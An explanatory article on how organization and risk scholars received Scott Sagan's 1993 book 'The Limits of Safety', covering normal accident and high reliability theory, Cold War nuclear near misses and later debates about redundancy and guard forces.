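# How organization and risk scholars received Scott Sagan's "The Limits of Safety"

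## What the book argued and how it tested two theories of accidents

*The Limits of Safety* is a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan about accidents and near-accidents with United States nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Sagan used formerly classified military records to compare two schools of organization theory. Normal accident theorists hold that some technologies will sooner or later produce serious accidents, however well people run them. High reliability theorists hold that good design and management can prevent such accidents. Sagan concluded that the record favoured the normal accident school. A section of the American Political Science Association gave the book its best book award for 1993, and organization theorists argued about it for decades.

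Sagan had to explain a safety record that looked very good. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, and no accident had started a nuclear war. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese-language teaching slides on the book's opening chapter, lists three reasons he gave for taking little comfort from this. History is full of events that had never happened before. Only a few countries had owned nuclear weapons, and for only about fifty years. Anyone estimating the risk ought to study near misses (events that could have led to a disaster but did not) as well as disasters.

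### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident began when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left valves shut on the pumps' lines. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. Cooling water drained out through it, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. An instrument misled the operators into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Nobody had planned for this combination of small faults.

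In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), Perrow traced accidents of this kind to two properties of a system. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled if one failure spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to stop it. Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with both properties, and by "normal" he meant inevitable, not frequent. Adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown.

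The two properties also require conflicting kinds of management. When parts interact in unexpected ways, operators need freedom to investigate and improvise, because managers at headquarters can't write procedures for faults they haven't imagined. When a failure spreads in seconds, operators have no time to investigate and must follow orders they have practiced beforehand, which requires central control. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but has plenty of slack, so it can leave its departments alone. A nuclear plant needs both central and local control, and Perrow thought no organization could supply both.

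### High reliability theory

Some organizations run dangerous technologies for years with hardly any serious failures, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how. Karlene Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick soon joined them. They did fieldwork in the federal air traffic control system, on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and at Pacific Gas and Electric, the California utility that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called such places high reliability organizations, meaning organizations from which society demands near failure-free operation.

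The Berkeley group observed organizations on ordinary working days, whereas accident researchers usually start with an accident and trace its causes. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) credits the group's approach with reinvigorating the study of high-risk organizations.

In a 1991 article on central and local control, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini found that the same organization changed its structure with the pace of the work. In quiet periods, an aircraft carrier's crew followed rank and standard procedure. When aircraft were landing in quick succession, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank. In an emergency, the crew switched to roles they had rehearsed. If that is right, Perrow's dilemma is less serious than it looks, because people can move between central and local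 control as conditions change. Perrow thought that better equipment and procedures had made air traffic control much less complex and loosened its coupling, so he did not see its good record as evidence against his theory.

Sagan drew four conditions for high reliability from this literature. First, leaders put safety ahead of other goals and communicate this consistently. Second, the organization relies on redundancy, meaning backup parts, people or channels, so that one failure does not bring down the whole. Third, people close to the danger have the authority to act, and a strong shared culture, maintained by constant training, leads them to act correctly. Fourth, the organization learns by trial and error and by simulating failures it has not yet had. La Porte and Rochlin later complained that this was not their theory.

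In a passage quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, Sagan described high reliability theorists' belief that well-designed organizations can be "significantly more rational and effective than can individuals". He did not think the theorists naive, but he took them to picture an organization as a closed, rational system with consistent goals, a formal structure and strong defences against outside influence. He contrasted this with the "garbage can" model of decision-making, in which an organization's members hold inconsistent goals, only partly understand their own technology, and drift in and out of decisions.

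### The design of the test

Sagan first looked for points on which the two theories make conflicting predictions. The table lists the main ones, following *Origens dos acidentes*.

| Subject | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | They are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety as a goal | Leaders give it priority | It competes with other goals |
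| Redundancy | It makes the system safer | It adds complexity, and so can cause accidents |
| Local authority | It allows quick, flexible responses to surprises | Complexity calls for it, but tight coupling calls for central control |
| Strong culture | It makes operations more reliable | Military-style discipline conflicts with democratic values |
| Training | Constant practice and simulation keep reliability high | Nobody can rehearse for dangers they have not imagined or find politically unacceptable |
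| Learning | Trial and error can work, with simulation to help | Denial of responsibility, under-reporting and rewritten histories cripple it |

Next he chose a case that ought to favour high reliability theory, even though an arsenal is the sort of system Perrow worried about. In his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan wrote that large arsenals are complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, so that a country under attack can retaliate promptly. Other features made the case hard for normal accident theory. There had never been an accidental detonation or an accidental war, and the country's top leaders badly wanted to prevent one. The military could isolate, train and discipline its members far more than any chemical company could. Secrecy also hid whatever had gone wrong, so a researcher who expected to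 find trouble might well find none. Evidence for normal accident theory from such a case would therefore support it more strongly than evidence from a badly run factory.

Sagan then used Perrow's theory to work out when and where complexity and tight coupling would make trouble likely. He searched the declassified files, some of which he obtained through Freedom of Information requests, to see whether trouble had occurred there. He also checked whether the conditions for high reliability had been present and whether they had made any difference.

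The problems Sagan found were mostly near misses, which are hard to interpret as evidence. He called this a Catch-22 because the more near misses a researcher finds, the more often the system has evidently avoided disaster. Someone who already believes in high reliability can count every one as a success. Counting near misses therefore could not decide between the two theories, so Sagan had to examine how each event ended, whether a planned safeguard had ended it, and what the organization changed afterwards.

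### The bear at Duluth

One such event took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Air Force had just scattered its interceptors, the fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, away from their home bases. Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Dispersal 1961-1964* explains that in war games, the kind of missile attack the Soviet Union might manage by 1965 could destroy most or all of the force at its home bases. Many of the dispersed aircraft carried nuclear rockets. The F-106, the type involved that night, had a single pilot.

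One of the receiving bases was Volk Field, an Air National Guard station in Wisconsin, where aircraft arrived on 23 and 25 October. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, the command's own history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, reports that these bases had few resources. Planners had expected the aircraft to stay for a few hours, and in most cases a single ordinary line connected a dispersal base to its sector headquarters.

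Late on 25 October a guard at the direction center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The shooting set off a sabotage alert across the region. According to Sagan's account in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could’ve Blown Up the World* (2021), a wiring mistake at Volk set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm. The pilots started their engines. A commander at Volk called Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. One of the pilots, Dan Barry, recalled in 2009 that they had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board, and that he almost expected to see missiles coming in.

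McMullen and colleagues agree about the guard and the fence, and say the animal was "probably a bear", but they place the mistaken scramble at Duluth. In their account, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron there could not identify the signal and ordered its alert aircraft to take off as a precaution, but they were recalled before any F-106 had left the ground. The squadron had moved other aircraft to Volk two days earlier, so the two accounts may describe separate events or the same one.

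Perrow's properties are easy to recognize in Sagan's version. A fence in Minnesota was connected to a runway in Wisconsin in a way nobody had intended, and there was very little time between the klaxon and take-off. A phone call and a man in a vehicle stopped the aircraft, and Sagan attributes escapes of this kind to individual good sense and luck. But a high reliability theorist could fairly reply that an officer who doubts an alarm, checks it through a second channel and acts on his own authority is doing what the theory recommends. McMullen and colleagues also report that Duluth changed its klaxon system afterwards to prevent a repeat, which is trial-and-error learning on a small scale. They judged the safety record at the dispersal bases excellent, with one minor aircraft accident due to the emergency, even though crews had been moving nuclear weapons in and out of poorly equipped airfields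 for a month. Sagan told Racket that many steps would still have separated the runway at Volk from an all-out exchange.

In another of the book's main cases, a test missile was launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California while nearby missiles were armed with nuclear warheads. Officers at Malmstrom in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and a test tape convinced warning officers that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. Sagan also found that nuclear-armed bombers had strayed into the Soviet warning net. Other main cases include the 1968 bomber crash near Thule in Greenland, the nuclear alert of October 1973, and the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980.

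### Four claims

Sagan's conclusions come apart into four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

1. The historical record fits normal accident theory better than high reliability theory. Safety problems turned up where Perrow's theory pointed, inside organizations with every reason and most of the means to avoid them.

2. Redundancy can cause accidents. If two backups each fail once in a thousand times, and independently, both fail together once in a million. A common-mode failure, a single cause that disables several supposedly independent backups at once, wipes out that gain, and each extra layer also makes the system harder to understand. Sagan added that organizations often install backups for reasons other than safety: to be seen to act after an accident, or because a unit gains budget and autonomy from running them.

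3. Interests and secrecy block learning. Senior officers have good reason to blame the operator, since this clears them and firing one person costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know it, and keep quiet. At Malmstrom someone altered the evidence before investigators could learn what the officers had done. According to Sagan's summary in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the commands left their procedures unchanged after the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and test-tape incidents, and repeated many of the same risky operations in the 1973 alert.

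4. The clean record owes something to luck. In several cases no planned safeguard ended the trouble, and a slightly different run of events might have ended it badly.

The third claim is Sagan's main addition to Perrow, who had mostly emphasized the structure of the technology. Later writers have tended to treat it as part of the theory. For example, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) cite both Sagan and Perrow as sources for the theory.

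Sagan conceded a good deal to the other side. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had ample money, intense training, layers of backup and leaders who gave high priority to preventing an accidental war. Its B-52s flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert around the time of the missile crisis without a reported accident. He also granted that the number of near misses alone cannot decide between the theories. His first claim therefore depends on his interpretation of how each episode ended, and a reader who thinks the phone call from Volk shows the system working can still dispute that claim.

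## The 1994 exchange: was the test fair?

The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed *The Limits of Safety* for *Sociological Forum* in 1993, under a title that paired Dr Strangelove with Dr Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published the theorists' own responses. La Porte wrote "A Strawman Speaks Up", and Perrow followed with "The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents". La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow, and Sagan closed the exchange with "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability". Whether Sagan's test was fair depends first on whether he had described the Berkeley group correctly.

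### Did the Berkeley group have a rival theory?

As his title indicates, La Porte thought Sagan had made up an opponent that was easy to refute. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, reports that La Porte denied any competition with Perrow and called the Berkeley research a follow-up to Perrow's work, but Perrow disagreed.

The group's history gives La Porte some support. Its members began their work two or three years after Perrow published *Normal Accidents*. In a longer version of the article, Bourrier explains that they had read the existing research and concluded, much as Perrow had, that organizations doing such dangerous work must fail sooner or later. Then they noticed that some were doing far better than that. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) points out that they set out to explain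 nearly error-free operation. They hadn't promised a theory of how to prevent accidents, and they didn't offer recommendations. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote in 1996.

In 1993 Rochlin called "high reliability", the group's name for these organizations, "both necessary and unfortunate". The group needed a label because the organizations differed from most of those that scholars had studied. But "high reliability" suggests that the group had measured them against a fixed, absolute standard, when it was judging how people managed a difficult technology from day to day. Rochlin thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Under that name, a near miss at a bomber base would look less like a refutation, since an organization can seek reliability and still fall short of it.

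Still, Sagan had earlier work to draw on. In 1990 Roberts listed the ways in which one such organization counteracted Perrow's two properties. According to Dekker and colleagues, it dealt with complexity through continuous training, jobs that kept functions separate and direct sources of information, and with tight coupling through redundancy, a differentiated hierarchy and bargaining. Roberts thus answered Perrow on his own terms, as La Porte and Consolini did in their carrier study.

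La Porte and Rochlin nevertheless held that the theories were compatible. As Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) summarize this view in *HRO and RE*, normal accidents happen under the conditions Perrow described, but less often than expected, and the Berkeley research explains why. However, Perrow had called such accidents rare without saying how rare, so nobody can tell how many fewer have happened than expected.

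The theories can also be reconciled in a way that is less favorable to the Berkeley side. Haavik and colleagues mention the possibility that the two sides were discussing different kinds of organization, with Perrow's warnings about redundancy applying to tightly coupled systems and the Berkeley examples coming from looser ones. If so, the theories don't contradict each other, but the Berkeley findings give little reason to think a nuclear arsenal is safe.

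La Porte was probably right that his group had no general theory of accidents, and Sagan was right that its findings implied something Perrow had ruled out. Later writers mostly kept Sagan's version. *Learning Processes for crisis management* (2021), for example, cites La Porte's 1994 protest as half of a dialogue between "High Reliability Theory" and its rival, then describes that theory using much the same conditions La Porte had objected to.

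### Fieldwork and files

Perrow's own complaint was about evidence. He accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied and losing their objectivity, which anthropologists call "going native".

The suspicion had some basis. The group needed its hosts' trust to gain access, and La Porte had been an infantry officer and attack pilot in the Marine Corps. Bourrier, who is sympathetic to the group, concedes that it never described its working methods very fully and that this may have contributed a little to the misunderstandings.

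The account Roberts did publish of the carrier research sounds careful enough. Over three years, three senior researchers from different disciplines followed two ships, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace of work allowed. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. Roberts said they spread out in this way to reduce individual bias. It would do less to reduce a bias that all three shared, such as admiration for the crew.

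Short visits can also miss rare failures. If a dangerous failure happens on a ship once every five years, the chance that it falls within a given ten-day trip is about 1 in 180. Even researchers who spent months at sea could see only competent work.

Sagan and Perrow worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong. These documents cover rare events that a visitor would miss, but they leave out most of what happens on other days. The Berkeley researchers at first assumed that operators tracked safety by counting errors and incidents, but on site they found that operators hardly thought about it that way. According to Dekker and colleagues, Rochlin came to see safety as the operators' shared belief that they could go on operating safely, which they maintained partly by preparing for surprises. An investigator's report is unlikely to contain much about that belief or how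 operators maintained it. It also won't mention a small fault that someone noticed and fixed, because there was nothing left to investigate.

The people who produced the files also had something to protect. Sagan himself argues that officers hide failures and rewrite their histories, so his documents probably understate how often things went wrong, which helps his case. This bias is less helpful to him on how episodes ended, because a crew that improvised a good solution outside the rules also had reason to keep it out of the file.

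A more serious limit is how the Berkeley group chose its cases. It picked air traffic control, the power company's grid operations and the carriers because they already met or exceeded society's demands, and it never sampled widely to see which organizations qualified. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically on many occasions but had not. The group judged reliability by rates, such as collisions per aircraft movement or outages per hour of service.

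Successes chosen in this way can show that something is possible. If a carrier that is complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense combines central and local control for years, Perrow's "no organization can" is too strong. Successes can also reveal shared traits, as one would expect if those traits were necessary. They can't show that the traits are sufficient, because an organization that failed might have had them all. La Porte more or less accepted this in 1996, when he wrote that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient and were not ready for others to copy.

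In the case Sagan studied, the Strategic Air Command had money, training, backups and worried leaders, but still had near misses. If those near misses count as failures, these traits were not enough to prevent failure.

### What near misses and a clean record can show

Two more episodes from Sagan's account of the missile crisis show why it is hard to remove that "if". On 27 October 1962, the pilot of a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, strayed over Siberia while on a mission to collect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests. Nobody had thought to cancel these flights during the crisis. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the U-2 but did not shoot it down. This is one of the better examples of luck, because no American safeguard governed what the Soviet pilots did.

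The false warning about Tampa came the next day. A satellite had come into a radar's view just as someone was running a test tape of a missile attack, so each error seemed to confirm the other. Officers realized their mistake when nothing exploded. Nobody had ordered a retaliation in the meantime, so although the outcome may also sound like luck, a defender of the system could say that waiting for confirmation was part of its design.

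Neither theory predicts how many near misses to expect, and defenders of either can explain away a bad result. If an organization qualifies as highly reliable by not having failed, a disaster just disqualifies it. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley group never considered NASA a high reliability organization, so the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia did not count against the group's findings. Excluding NASA is fair as long as the researchers decide which organizations qualify before they know the results.

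The definitions in normal accident theory make it hard to refute. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports the objection that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are too vague to test. Its case study of a gas blow-out at the Snorre A oil platform illustrates the problem. Before the blow-out, the staff planning the work on the well did not think it especially complex, and an offshore platform could easily have passed for a tightly coupled but fairly simple system. During the blow-out, the crew could not see what was happening in the well, and the remedies were themselves dangerous. A ship bringing more drilling mud might have ignited the gas, and the crew had no main power to pump the mud because of the same risk. SINTEF suggests that complexity and coupling can rise during an event, as Weick had argued in 1990.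 This may well be true, but if theorists can call a system complex after it has surprised everybody, no accident can count as evidence against the theory.

Careful users of the theory do exclude some accidents. SINTEF's other case is a train collision at Åsta, on a single-track line in Norway. Railways are tightly coupled, since two trains on one track can't swerve, but their parts mostly interact in predictable ways. The collision resembled one from 1975, and several people had warned that another could happen. The researchers found it hard to call this a normal accident, because the line had lacked obvious defences and there was little mystery about how it failed.

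A study would refute normal accident theory if it rated systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents, then found that those rated high on both did no worse for the same amount of activity. Evidence against high reliability theory would be organizations that had all the traits it favours and still failed as often as careless ones. Sagan partly tested Perrow's theory by using it to predict where trouble would occur and then finding it there. But he had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much better or worse the nuclear commands did than other organizations would have done.

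The absence of an accidental nuclear war is even weaker evidence than the near misses. If the chance *p* of such a war is the same every year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When Sagan's book appeared in 1993, 48 years after the first nuclear weapons, the upper bound was about 6% a year, which would mean a nearly even chance of such a war in any given decade. In 2026, after 81 years, it is 3.7%.

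The record is also of little help in distinguishing between smaller risks. With a yearly risk of 1%, the probability of 48 clean years in a row is 62%. With a risk ten times smaller, it is 95%. A clean record would be unsurprising in either case, so someone who started out unsure between the two risks should still be fairly unsure after seeing it. Also, people can look back on the record only if no such war has killed them.

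Air traffic control allows a much tighter bound, because *n* can be the number of aircraft movements. A million movements without a collision would put the upper bound on the collision rate at three in a million. Good results therefore gave the Berkeley group evidence about the organizations it studied that decades without a nuclear accident could not provide about an arsenal.

The same arithmetic makes "inevitable" a somewhat weaker claim. Any constant risk above zero makes an accident nearly certain if people run the technology for long enough. A high reliability theorist could accept this about an aircraft carrier without conceding anything important. The important question is whether the expected wait is thirty years or thirty thousand, and Perrow's theory does not provide an estimate.

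### Interests and power

As his title indicates, Perrow thought Sagan's book had enhanced normal accident theory. The enhancement that attracted the most later interest was political, and Sagan developed it in his own 1994 article. Dekker and Nyce (2013) summarize his argument in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*. People inside an organization pursue narrow agendas and compete for scarce resources, so warnings do not reach those who could use them. Some incidents stay hidden, and when a failure is too visible to hide, the most powerful people involved often get their interpretation accepted. Sagan wanted organizations to bring such conflicts of interest into the open and asked for "constant awareness that politics pervades organizations that manage hazardous technologies".

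Perrow had made part of this point in 1984, in a passage that Dekker and Nyce quote. He wrote that investigators usually begin by assuming that the operator failed, and stop there if they can, since finding a faulty design would mean shutdowns and expensive refitting. Sagan extended the point from blame to learning, arguing that if the powerful decide what an accident meant, they also decide which lessons the organization takes from it.

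Dekker and Nyce use two Boeing 737 crashes to illustrate Sagan's point about protecting narrow interests. The manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal, but the rudder's power-control units turned out to need a very expensive fix. After the fix, crashes of this sort stopped. The case does illustrate Sagan's point, but it also shows the manufacturer failing to protect its interests in the end. A secret nuclear command faces much less outside investigation and public anger than civil aviation does.

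The Berkeley group's findings raise a different difficulty for Sagan. Dekker and colleagues report that people in the organizations the group studied were unusually willing to report errors, and that their superiors rewarded them for it. If this is accurate, self-interest does not always lead to silence, and a political theory needs to explain why it does in some places and not in others. Part of the answer may be society's demand for near failure-free operation, which was part of the group's definition of high reliability but which, according to Bourrier, later users of the label tended to forget. That pressure could give people a reason to be honest, but only if outsiders can find out what is going on, and in Sagan's cases they usually couldn't.

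Dekker and Nyce are not fully satisfied with Sagan's account either. They group it with work that treats power as a possession, something a person can have more or less of and use to control the story. Remedies based on this idea tend to give junior staff the right to speak up. A hospital can tell its surgical residents to challenge the senior surgeon, but they will still need that surgeon's letter of recommendation. On this view, exposing conflicts of interest would be a start, but the people who learned of them might not be able to do much about them.

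### Did Sagan invent the controversy?

Bourrier asks this question and answers "Probably not". The group's early papers already discussed Perrow and showed its determination to build a different framework. In 1988 Roberts said pointedly that Perrow, a sociologist, looked at these organizations as an engineer would. Perrow and La Porte had known each other's subject since they both took part in the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island.

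Bourrier does credit Sagan with starting the public debate. He was the first to present the two bodies of work as competitors, and he called one optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte objected to being cast as Perrow's rival, but Bourrier thinks the Berkeley project would have been less well known without the book.

Perrow saw some common ground between the two schools. According to Bourrier, he recognized that both had given weight to a view of hazardous systems that differed from that of the engineers and economists. Haavik and colleagues, who describe the later debate as a deadlock, think Sagan's empirical work keeps its value whether or not anyone can really test the two theories against each other. Bourrier also credits the dispute over methods with encouraging, probably by accident, more researchers to observe dangerous work during normal operations.

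## What later evidence says about backup systems and learning from near misses

Sagan claims that backup systems can cause accidents and that the organizations in charge of nuclear weapons learn badly from their near misses. Neither claim depends on whether the theories were ever rivals.

### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's main example of a dangerous backup was a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs that crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland on 21 January 1968. Thule had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles on their way to North America. If the base went silent, commanders in the United States would not know whether a line had failed or a Soviet weapon had hit the base. As *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains, the Strategic Air Command therefore kept a bomber circling at 35,000 feet so that its crew could look down and report.

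Six hours into the flight the crew complained of the cold. Someone had put foam cushions by a heating vent, and when the crew drew in more hot air the cushions caught fire. Six of the seven men on board survived. The aircraft hit the ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan considered what would have happened if the bomber had crashed on the base and one of its weapons had detonated. The radar, the ordinary communications and the bomber would all have gone silent at once, as they would in a Soviet attack. The bomber was there as a backup to help commanders rule out false alarms, but its crash could have convinced them that an attack was under way.

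But the same backup, a B-52 patrol near Thule, had once worked. According to a list of mishaps that the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation published, drawing on Sagan's book, the lines from the warning radars to the Strategic Air Command went dead in November 1961. The lines were supposed to be independent but all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews prepared for take-off until a B-52 near Thule confirmed that the base was still there. The patrol therefore protected commanders against one common-mode failure while exposing them to another. Sagan showed that the second danger was real, but nobody has worked out which was larger.

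The United States did learn from the crash. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) calls it the "final straw" after several accidents with airborne nuclear weapons, and *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* dates the end of airborne alert to the following day. The response may have been quick partly because the Air Force couldn't keep this accident secret. The crash caused a political crisis in Denmark, which officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory (National Security Archive, *The United States and Greenland*, 2025).

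Engineers have also made the bombs themselves safer in ways that don't require another crew or layer of monitoring. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson credits simple mechanical devices and three principles. Barriers isolate the detonators from stray electricity, the arming signal has a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to imitate, and vital parts stop working before the barriers fail.

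### Would more guards make a nuclear site safer?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (*Risk Analysis*, 2004), Sagan described three ways adding guards could backfire.

Sagan explained common-mode failure with jet engines, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would do this. If each engine has a small probability *p* of failing, and any one engine can keep the aircraft up, then a single-engine aircraft crashes with probability *p*. The probability falls to about 0.8*p* with two engines but rises to about 1.2*p* with three, which is higher than with one.

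A hostile insider is the equivalent of an engine fire for a guard force. Suppose each guard independently has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop an outside attacker and a 0.01 chance of being a hostile insider, and that one insider can defeat the whole force. With *n* guards, the probability of total failure is 1 − (1 − 0.2^*n*)(0.99^*n*). The table compares this with a force that has no insiders, and with one that only two or more insiders can defeat (a lone insider doesn't help stop the attacker).

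| Guards | No insiders | One insider defeats the force | Only two or more insiders defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

In the middle column, the fourth guard makes things worse because the extra risk of betrayal outweighs the small gain in protection against outsiders. The turning point depends heavily on the numbers. If only one guard in a thousand is hostile, the fifth guard is the last one who helps.

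Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to catch problems. It can affect guards, who know they are backups, but not spare engines. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspected that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. This is a guess, because nobody knows whether fewer reviewers would have noticed the error. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal model that cites Sagan, shows that free-riding could make a system with more backups less reliable.

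The third is overcompensation, in which people use a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk. Sagan's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas leaked through a booster joint. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup to the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried about the effect of cold on the first ring. Managers who had wanted to postpone changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second, but the cold stiffened both rings.

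The sociologist Diane Vaughan had argued that the managers were following rules under which NASA had come to accept growing risks. Sagan thought this didn't explain why nobody pressed harder for a delay, which he attributed to faith in the backup. The managers' testimony supports him, but they gave it after the disaster, when they had reason to look for a respectable explanation. Challenger is also a good example of common-mode failure, so it is hard to say how much overcompensation contributed to the disaster.

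### The replies

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, published in the same issue, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are not like spare parts and gave more reasons for concern. Sites that expand quickly may overwork their guards, rush background checks or hold down pay. But he pointed out that none of this shows that more guards wouldn't help, and that Sagan had not recommended against hiring them.

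Bunn showed that Sagan's result depended heavily on his assumptions about shirking. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards are best, with an 84% chance of stopping it, and six are useless. Bunn kept the rest of the example but had every additional guard lower each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The chance of stopping the attack then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a 5% reduction, it quickly approaches 100%.

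Bunn thought his version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so experienced people evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse as a force grows. This wouldn't persuade Sagan, who holds that organizations often add safeguards to be seen to act. Bunn's other arguments are stronger. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so a bigger force may make each of them braver. A bigger force can also put two people on every critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards does much less damage than one among five. The last column of the table shows how much this matters.

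Bunn also objected to measuring effectiveness without saying how many attackers there are. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, distinguish "true redundancy", where only the best performer's output matters, from "expanded capacity", where everyone's output adds up. Several radio links carrying the same message are an example of the first, and more tanks in an army are an example of the second. Guards in a gunfight are mostly expanded capacity, so the twentieth guard may be valuable against ten attackers even if the third adds little against one.

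In his commentary, as Ghaffarzadegan summarizes it in *How a System Backfires*, John Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe. He wanted analysts to consider the logic of a system's operation as well as its design. Challenger's backup ring looked fine on a drawing, but in operation it also gave managers a reason to launch.

Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation, first in a 2007 conference paper and then in a 2008 article in *Risk Analysis*. The model starts with eight guards where ten are needed. Managers notice the gap after a delay and hire to close it. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the target and stays there.

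Common-mode failure makes hiring more guards backfire. Supervisors can properly watch ten guards, and once the force exceeds that number by 20%, the chance of infiltration is twenty times higher. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, so managers hire more guards, and supervisors have even more guards to watch. Security falls before it reaches the target level, and managers keep hiring until they reach the budget limit.

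Social shirking alone does not cause a lasting decline in the model, though it wastes guards and makes common-mode failure worse. This result depends on how the model represents shirking. In the conference version, ten guards work at full strength, but twelve work at 70%, equal to 8.4 guards at full strength, so adding two guards weakens the force. Security recovers because effectiveness never drops below 55%, which lets managers make up the loss by hiring about five more guards. Managers could not make up the loss this way if effectiveness fell to zero, as Sagan assumes.

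Overcompensation alone doesn't backfire either. Managers open more risky sites when they feel secure and cut back when they don't. But Ghaffarzadegan reports in the 2008 article that the expansion continues until the system is vulnerable to common-mode failure, however weak the attackers were at first. The remedy is to expand supervision along with the force.

All of these numbers are assumptions, so the simulation tests Sagan's reasoning but provides little evidence about real guards. Bunn suggested getting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with laser weapons. But the guards know when a test is happening, and they are least likely to shirk then.

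### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Sagan also used a series of false missile warnings to study learning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to call President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. Redundancy worked as engineers intend, because the computer fault behind the warning did not affect the sensors.

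The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the 1979 warning to a technician who put a training tape into the computer by mistake. The National Security Archive blames routine testing on an overworked system, which puts more of the responsibility on whoever designed and paid for it. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, reports that nobody could reproduce the failure. Either way, test data had reached a live warning system, as it had in 1962, when officers thought a missile was about to hit Tampa. The hazard was still there seventeen years later, which is good evidence for Sagan.

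On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed another attack. Borning (1987) writes that officers doubted it because NORAD itself saw nothing, the numbers made no sense and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD then left the system as it was, hoping the error would recur and reveal its cause. The error recurred three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again.

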